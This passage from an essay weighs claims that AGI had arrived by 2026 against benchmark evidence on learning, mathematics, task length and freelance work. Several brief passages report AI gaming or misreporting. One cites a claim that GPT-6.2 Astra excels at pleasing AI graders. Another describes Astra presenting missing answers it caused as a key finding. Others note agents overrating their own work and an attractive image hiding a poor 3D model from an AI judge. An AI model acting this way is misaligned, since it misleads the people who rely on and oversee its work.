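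The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, rejects judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He argues that an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible conversation would behave just like an intelligent speaker, yet nobody would call it intelligent. We credit strangers with intelligence partly because we know they are human, he says, and using that knowledge is not bias. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Nature argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on how a thing behaves and works, not on what it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism can therefore accept all the test results without accepting that AGI has arrived.

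Chen and colleagues had anticipated many objections. Some of these disputes would end if both sides agreed on a definition, while others need measurements.

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs have no model of the physical world | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if circumstances differed | A definition of "world model", then tests of such predictions |
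| LLMs set no goals of their own | An oracle that answers only when asked can still be intelligent | A definition |
| LLMs have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio | A definition |
| LLMs confidently state falsehoods | This is becoming rarer, and people have false memories too | Measurements of how often they err, and whether they can tell when they might |
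| LLMs need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year | A choice between skill and speed of learning |

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found an inconsistency in the answer about bodies. Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks that humans can do, and some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, so they cannot dismiss a demand for those tasks as a bias towards humans. They could remove the inconsistency by limiting the definition to tasks that need no body, as Morris and colleagues do.

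Disputes over measurements matter much more to the capability premise than disputes over definitions. An employer would use Maudlin's table if it existed, because it would do the job. But an employer who cannot predict when a system will be confidently wrong has to pay somebody to check its work. The Nature argument is a reasonable case that LLMs are intelligent in a sense we apply to people, but it does not show that they can do people's jobs.

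### Huang's billion-dollar company

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, made his first claim in March 2026 on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fridman asked when an AI might be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang replied, "I think it's now," and added, "I think we've achieved AGI" (Haynes, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Made a Bold AGI Proclamation*).

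According to TechSpot, Huang's evidence was the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw and the possibility that one of them would produce a viral app. Barrientos argues in *The Billion-Dollar Asterisk* that the claim collapsed when Huang conceded that 100,000 such agents could not build Nvidia. The concession seems less damaging than that, because hardly any human founder could build Nvidia either and Fridman had asked about a much smaller company. The claim's weakness is that a briefly popular app would meet only part of Fridman's test, which also required the AI to run the company.

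The test is also a strange standard for human-level ability. Most people could never build a billion-dollar company, so a machine could fail the test and still match most people. A machine could also reach that valuation through luck or investors' excitement about AI. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, contrasted Huang's claim with recent research papers that concluded AGI had not arrived and proposed new ways to measure it.

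Huang had an obvious interest in the answer, since AI companies train and run their models on chips Nvidia sells. Developers have an interest too. TechRadar's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* points out that making AGI seem close is a way to attract investors.

### Brockman and Huang on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back would date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding, "I think it might be about this model" (quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

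OpenAI was more careful than Brockman and did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay, "An Alien Mind", with the release. He wrote that AI can only "simulate facets of human behaviour", Tom's Hardware reports in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Brockman's remark is therefore best read as the opinion of a senior executive whose company was launching a product.

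Two days later Chase Lochmiller called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller is the chief executive of Crusoe, which had built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang replied on 6 September with a post that began "AGI has arrived" and said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with another 400,000 coming. The Next Web (2026) described the exchange as one between the seller of the chips and the builder of the data centre.

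The AGI Society observed a few days later that neither Brockman nor Huang had defined AGI or given a test for it. One obvious definition to use is the one in OpenAI's Charter. Business Standard judges that Astra comes closer than earlier OpenAI models to the autonomy in that definition, but the requirement to outperform people at most economically valuable work is harder to meet. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with many steps. A proper comparison would require workers' results on the same tasks, but a score of that size is not evidence that Astra outperforms people at most paid work.

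The best evidence that AGI has arrived concerns learning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports almost perfect scores on a very hard mathematics test and on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small game worlds whose rules the player must discover. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was much lower with the standard harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline. The number of actions measures how much experience a player needs with an unfamiliar world. Learning from little experience is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, and critics had long said that LLMs couldn't do it.

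Information Age reports that ARC Prize, the non-profit organisation that runs the test, nevertheless said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the game worlds are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the test covers adaptation to new problems but leaves out many other parts of intelligence. A bookkeeper, for instance, has to notice that an invoice looks wrong, decide whom to ask about it, and deal with clients who may change their instructions halfway through. Success at the games makes it more plausible that a system could learn such work, but someone still has to test it on that work.

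### Astra against the proposed tests

The AGI Society, which has a research conference and journal, compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. Some are fairly easy to run on a text-based model. Others need a robot. In the Coffee Test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must make coffee in an unfamiliar home. The list also includes Nilsson's employment test, measures of video-game learning and research on self-driving cars.

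The comparison found large gaps in the evidence. The AGI Society could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed components of general intelligence. Astra might well pass some of these tests, but Huang announced a general ability based on evidence about only some of its parts.

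The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. A more capable, unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and check it. If the proof survives independent scrutiny, it will be impressive evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together, but it would not show that Astra could have found the proof itself.

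Marcus prefers a test of ten very different tasks that he devised with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, when they made a bet at the end of 2024. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. When OpenAI introduced Astra, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. A poster quoted his remarks in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion. Marcus has a stake in the result, so an independent judge's verdict would be stronger evidence than his.

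He also attacked Huang's post, saying that it contained "no evidence and no definitions" and amounted to "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Forrester, a market research firm, agrees in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Huang's claim sounded like marketing. But it argues that AGI has arrived at a low level of competence, and it accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. It points out that Marcus had helped to develop the ten-domain definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, and then turned to the ten tasks, several of which seem to require superintelligence.

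Forrester's complaint is sound when a system fails the tasks. If hardly any person could do eight of the ten, a machine that fails them may still match people. But a system that managed eight such different tasks would be hard to dismiss as narrow. The ten tasks can therefore help to confirm a claim of AGI, but they are poorly suited to refuting one. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is better for refuting claims because many people meet its standard. GPT-5 fell well short of that standard, and assessing a claim about Astra would require a new score.

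### Is AGI a milestone?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think it matters very little who is right about whether AGI has arrived. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and whose use had immediate consequences. They argue that AGI has no such moment, because no particular level of ability makes a system suddenly transform the world.

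Their reason is that economic effects depend on adoption. Firms have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt the law. This took decades with electricity and computing. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was remarkable for how long the growth lasted. On this view, a company's declaration of AGI gives nobody a reason to act, and people can judge only in retrospect whether a particular system was transformative.

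The reaction to Huang's post weakly supports this view. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that investors did not care. But they may have disbelieved Huang, or share prices may already have reflected what they expected of Astra.

One answer to Kapoor and Narayanan is that some thresholds do have immediate effects. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance, which crossed a threshold the company had set in advance. Axios reports that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests and gave only a small group of trusted testers access to the most powerful of these abilities. The threshold had these effects because it described a specific ability and came with a planned response, while Huang's post used "AGI" without either.

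A second answer is that firms could adopt an AI system faster than they adopted earlier technologies if it could learn on the job, though they would still need to trust it and the law would have to allow it. Electricity spread slowly partly because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. A firm that hires a new accountant does not have to redesign anything, because the accountant learns how the firm works. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves said that even a much more competent version of o3 with the same design could not gain new skills from experience without further training. An AI system that could do so might be a milestone after all, although this would probably become clear over months of use rather than at launch.

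Slow adoption would only delay the outcome predicted in the obsolescence argument, which is about where wages eventually end up and includes no date. Kapoor and Narayanan also dispute the outcome itself. Like Togelius, they expect people to keep moving to tasks that haven't been automated yet. Whether that happens depends on how quickly machines learn the new tasks, and no declaration of AGI so far has included a measurement of that speed.

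## What tests show about present systems

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring how quickly a machine learns something new. In its small games, the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The only feedback is the new state of the game after each action.

Before the launch, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, play the games. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. A system scores well if it finishes levels without using many more actions than that. People can solve every game, but a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

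ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and at six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider's harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses the game record when it grows too long.

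In July, OpenAI had tested how the harness affected an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to interpret the game again at each move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

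The model is the same in both columns of the table, so the gap comes from the software around it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. It also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures came from different harnesses. On the standard harness alone, the rise was still very large, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

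The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the higher figure is a better guide to what an employer would get, because a firm would normally use Astra with software that preserves its reasoning. OpenAI also says the changed settings do not specifically target these games. With those settings and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game, and Astra did not. This result supports the capability premise in an area where LLMs had long looked weak. However, it concerns learning within one game, so it is little evidence of whether a system would still have a skill weeks later. The run that scored 99.9% also cost $18,817, so a system that learns from few actions is not necessarily cheap.

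### Expert problems

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Each problem has a definite answer that a program can check. Tier 4 contains the hardest, research-level problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later corrected errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the revised Tier 4 of June 2026 has 43 problems.

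On the revised version, OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73.2% for Claude Opus 5, from its rival Anthropic. Small differences mean little with so few problems. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 87.8%, a difference of about one problem. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores no longer distinguish the best models.

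This is strong evidence that AI can match experts at some very hard intellectual work. But this work suits present training methods because somebody else has already stated the question exactly and a computer can check the answer. A mathematics score is a poor predictor of performance elsewhere, as Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench, the test of multi-step business processes, shows. Newer models score higher but are still far from saturating the test. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 51.4% for Fable 5.2 and 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

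### Length of task

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail at it. It collects tasks, most of them in software, and records or estimates how long skilled people take over each. It then has a model attempt them all and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- P is the probability that the model succeeds.
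- t is the time a skilled person needs for the task.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.
- β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon is the time a person takes to do the task. A model with an eight-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, and it may finish the others in twenty minutes each.

An employer would usually want a success rate above 50%. Suppose h is eight hours and β is 1. An 80% success rate means four successes for each failure, so (t/h) must be a quarter, and the 80% horizon is two hours. If β is 0.5, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is only half an hour. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, also showed a wide gap, with horizons of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

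Another way to measure reliability is to repeat the same question. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes AA-AnalystAgent, a test based on real spreadsheets and reports. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard, a model would need to answer correctly about 91% of the time to get this score.

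In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR used a revised set of tasks and estimated the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about three and a half hours for GPT-5, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Later estimates were about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

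The last figure is a lower bound because METR is running out of hard tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in the set, the curve crosses 50% beyond the data, and a few chance failures can move the estimate by many hours. METR therefore calls values above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. The rise up to 16 hours is good evidence of progress in software work, and several forecasters extrapolate from it, but the method can no longer rank the best models.

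### Paid work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan et al., 2025) tests AI models on the kind of work people are paid to do, across 44 occupations. Experienced professionals supplied tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's version with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2 on the same measure.

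OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects from fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. That gain does not show how either model compares with a professional.

The second test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), produced very different results. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the Upwork platform. The researchers came from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different cut of stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care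 firm. The professionals spent a mean of 28.9 hours on each project (median 11.5) and charged a median of $200.

Three people compare each result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the job commissioned. The majority decides. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, GPT-5 reached 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.8%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than average.

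Graders agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two graders who each rejected 98% of the work at random would agree about 96% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and the decisions become closer. Most of the failures in the first round were clear. One agent submitted eight seconds of video when the client had ordered eight minutes. About 36% of the deliverables were incomplete, and 18% included corrupted files.

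### Why the two tests disagree

How close a model seems to replacing professionals can depend heavily on the test. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but completed at most 2.5% of the projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, according to the index's leaderboard. Both tests compare the model's work with a professional's, so the basic grading method cannot explain the gap.

Much of the difference in results comes from the kind of work tested. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering activities that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. Their own test includes projects in architecture, product design, animation and audio production, where the worker has to operate specialised software and then look at or listen to the result. Agents often failed to detect their own mistakes in these projects. They did much better at writing reports, producing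 logos and coding interactive charts.

GDPval also tests parts of a job, whereas a freelance client pays for a complete project. An architect's assistant who writes excellent letters but draws unusable floor plans has done some professional work without producing the plan the client needs. A high GDPval score is therefore better evidence that AI can help professionals than that it can take over their projects.

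The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates on the Remote Labor Index stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer, even though a longer project gives an agent more chances to go wrong. Models fail to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finish some coding that would take a person hours. With so few successes, a weak relationship between length and failure would be hard to detect, but the strong one that METR finds in software is clearly missing. A horizon of 16 hours for programming therefore gives no assurance that a model can complete 16 hours of architecture work.

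### The rise on the Remote Labor Index

Scores on the index have since risen quickly. The first five rows below come from the test's organisers and the last four from Anthropic.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
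| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the rise comes from better test conditions. In the first round, an agent could spend up to $30 on a project. The Center for AI Safety later gave GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent to criticise each draft as a demanding client would, because the first agent tended to overrate its own work. As with ARC-AGI-3, these scores measure a model together with its harness.

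If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project and succeeded at 15.8% of them, each accepted project would cost about $950 in attempts, compared with the average of $633 that the freelancers charged. Most runs stopped before the limit, so the actual cost was lower, but someone would also have to be paid to find the acceptable work among the failures.

Results also depend on who grades the work. The Center tuned an AI judge to match human graders' overall verdict on earlier models, then tried using it in their place. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a grader could see only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the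 right order, so it could track progress, but it could not measure how much work was acceptable.

Anthropic reported the 41.3% for Fable 5.2, its own product, and the figure would be more secure if the Center and Scale AI confirmed it. If it holds, an agent can now complete about two in five of these projects to a professional standard, roughly a year after the best agent completed one in forty. In 2025 the index was among the strongest evidence against the capability premise. It now shows that the premise is still false for most of these projects but true for a growing share of them. Astra's 20.8% also confirms that a system can be near-perfect at mathematics without being similarly skilled at commissioned work.

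### Open-ended work

Unlike freelance work done to a client's brief, research involves deciding what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the model could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions ended similarly. Two cases are very few, and the researchers may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, the agents coped with the programming but fell short on the research, which fits the pattern in the other tests.

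Success rates can also include tasks that people helped complete. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. These successes do not show that the system could do the work alone, which the capability premise requires. A system that needs occasional correction is still useful, though, and one person may be able to supervise several.

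Epoch tested models on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. They count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every submission. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. Spotting that error takes someone who understands the experiment, so a person who relied on Astra for the 65% it gets right would still have to check everything.

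Scoring by separate requirements can make work look more finished than it is. A report that meets thirteen of twenty requirements scores 65%, but a client who needs all twenty cannot use it. Mazeika and colleagues abandoned detailed checklists because a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

Epoch's result also understates progress in one respect. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing tasks that machines can already do, the average score may stay low while the amount of automated work grows. The remaining tasks have proved difficult, however. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard for employees.

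The commentator thezvi describes a similar weakness in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, tests with AI graders will overrate this model in particular.

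### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests supply a clear goal. The Remote Labor Index uses briefs provided by the freelancers who did the original projects, and the organisers checked that each brief contained enough information to finish the job. Many real clients start with a vaguer request and change it when they see a draft.

The index also omits work that involves other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring because it requires talking to the client, and project management because it requires a team. They also left out jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Even a perfect score would not show whether an agent could persuade a reluctant colleague to share figures or tell a client that a plan is bad.

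Some of these exclusions favour the agents, but the lack of client contact counts against them. A human freelancer can ask questions and revise a draft after the client complains, while an agent on the index cannot consult the client at all. Some of the rejected projects might have needed only one round of comments. The automation rate therefore probably understates what an agent could deliver with a client willing to give feedback, though the client's time would then add to the cost of the project.

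The tests include little physical work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1. However, Anthropic ran the test itself, and a simulation is easier than working on a building site. The gap in physical work does not affect the capability premise, but it does affect how many jobs a purely digital system could take over. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by a definition limited to intellectual tasks done on a computer. He notes that this definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many.

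For the capability premise, the most important thing these tests leave out is time spent in a job. An agent on the Remote Labor Index has at most 24 hours and starts each project knowing nothing about the client. An accountant who has spent six months at a firm knows which supplier always invoices twice and which manager's estimates run high, and much of her value comes from knowing such things without looking them up. None of these tests runs long enough to show whether a machine could acquire such knowledge.

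## The case that language-model progress will reach human level

No test of present systems shows that they can hold down a job. People who expect LLM progress to reach human level anyway argue from the rate of improvement, in four steps:

1. Larger models with more training data predict text better, and better prediction brings wider skill.
2. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning make the skill reliable, at least where a computer can check the result.
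3. The length of task that models can complete doubles every few months, and a few more doublings would take it to a month or a year of human work.
4. AI systems now help with AI research, so the doublings may start to come faster.

The fourth step affects only the date. If the trend in the third continued for some other reason, AI would still get there.

### Larger models and more data

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out how the prediction penalty falls as models grow, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

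L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the average penalty per token.
- N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next. The estimate was 1.69.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
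- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training text, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, which gives a loss of about 1.94. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would require about a hundred times the computing power and lower the loss to about 1.81. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token would rise from 14% to 16%. Researchers at Epoch later refitted the data and got somewhat different constants, but a curve of the same general shape.

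The formula supports the optimists' case because its curve is smooth, so a developer can estimate how much better a larger model will predict text before paying to train it. But each further gain costs much more than the last, and the formula measures only how well a model predicts tokens, which is not what employers pay for.

A model's skills may improve unevenly as its loss falls. The loss is an average over every token, and most of the tokens in a contract are routine, so a model could become much better at the one clause that decides a dispute while its average loss hardly changed. Errors also compound over long tasks. On a 50-step task that a single mistake ruins, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 0.5% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 60%. A modest improvement per step can therefore look like a sudden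 new ability. Some skills, such as judging by feel whether a pipe joint is tight, barely appear in text.

Test scores have nevertheless risen steadily with scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch's data that a model gains about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The gain per tenfold increase has stayed roughly constant over many orders of magnitude of compute, and scores show no sign so far of levelling off. However, a higher benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can do a job better.

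Continued scaling depends on money as well as on whether the scaling curve holds. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by a team including Legg and Hutter, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, according to i-SCOOP. Better hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5, more investment 2.5 and more efficient algorithms at least 3. Investment cannot grow 2.5-fold a year for long, because ten years at that rate would multiply spending about 9,500 times.

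If the overall rate did hold, it would also support the cost premise. In the report's example, the world can run only 1,000 copies of an AGI at first, but 100 million five years later. Tim Genewein, who worked on the report, suggests that an intellectual task that takes $1 billion of computing today might take only $1,000 in ten years, according to the Russian article *Что будет после AGI*.

### Rewards for correct answers, and time to think

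Pretraining teaches a model to continue text as people would, including their mistakes, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards it for correct answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear example in January 2025 with its R1 models. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The training procedure then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.

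Suppose 4 answers out of 16 are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that succeeds at least occasionally.

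DeepSeek trained one version, R1-Zero, without any human examples of reasoning. During training, its success rate on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The pretrained model was the same before and after, so this is unusually clear evidence that the training caused the improvement. The model also began to write much longer answers in which it checked and revised its work.

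People call producing those longer answers reasoning at run time. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can work out little if it has to answer at once. Writing out intermediate steps lets it do more calculation in total and use each result in the next step. It may also detect a contradiction and start again.

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first widely used model built this way. On the same AIME, OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o scored 12% and o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking o1's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem raised its score to 83%. Scores rose steadily as the model used more computing power on each problem, but each equal gain required multiplying that computing power.

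Developers used the same general approach to raise FrontierMath scores to near-perfect by September 2026. They also changed their pretraining, data and harnesses in that period, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning alone. The R1-Zero result makes a small share seem implausible.

It remains disputed how far the gains carry over to work that no program can mark, such as negotiating with a supplier.

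### Extending the trend in task length

METR's time horizon allows a rough estimate of when models will reach a given horizon. In its first study, in 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates for recent models are closer to four months. The calculation here starts from a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, the month of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching a horizon of t hours takes log₂(t/16) doublings.

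| Target, at 50% success | Doublings needed | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months, around June 2027 | 24 months, around April 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months, around August 2028 | 49 months, around May 2030 |

An employer would want a success rate above 50%. With β = 1, as in the earlier example, the 80% horizon is two doublings behind the 50% horizon. A model would then complete month-long tasks 80% of the time around February 2028 on the faster trend, or June 2029 on the slower one.

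These dates assume that the doubling time stays constant. The past trend depended on rapid growth in computing power, and a shortage of electricity or capital could slow that growth. The starting point is also uncertain, because 16 hours was a lower bound. If the true figure was 32 hours, every date moves one doubling time earlier.

A larger assumption is that software tasks are representative of other work. Longer projects in the Remote Labor Index were no harder for agents than shorter ones, which suggests that software tasks are not representative.

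A year's employment may also not be a 2,000-hour task. Much of an accountant's year is spent on jobs that take a few hours or days, and a machine with a horizon of one week might be able to do nearly all of them. If so, the table is too pessimistic. But METR's tasks, like the other tests, leave out what an employee learns over months in a job. The calculation is a reasonable guide to when AI might complete very large software projects, but a much weaker guide to when it could replace office workers in general.

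### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI company can improve its models by finding training methods that produce more ability from the same computing power. If its models help find those methods, each better model speeds up work on the next one. This is a weaker form of I. J. Good's argument, because people can still do part of the work.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, ask when such a loop would become self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. In simplified notation, their condition is:

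r × s × c > 1

- r is the return to research, the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency from a 1% rise in research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so r is about 1.
- s is the proportional rise in research effort when the company's AI improves by one ECI point.
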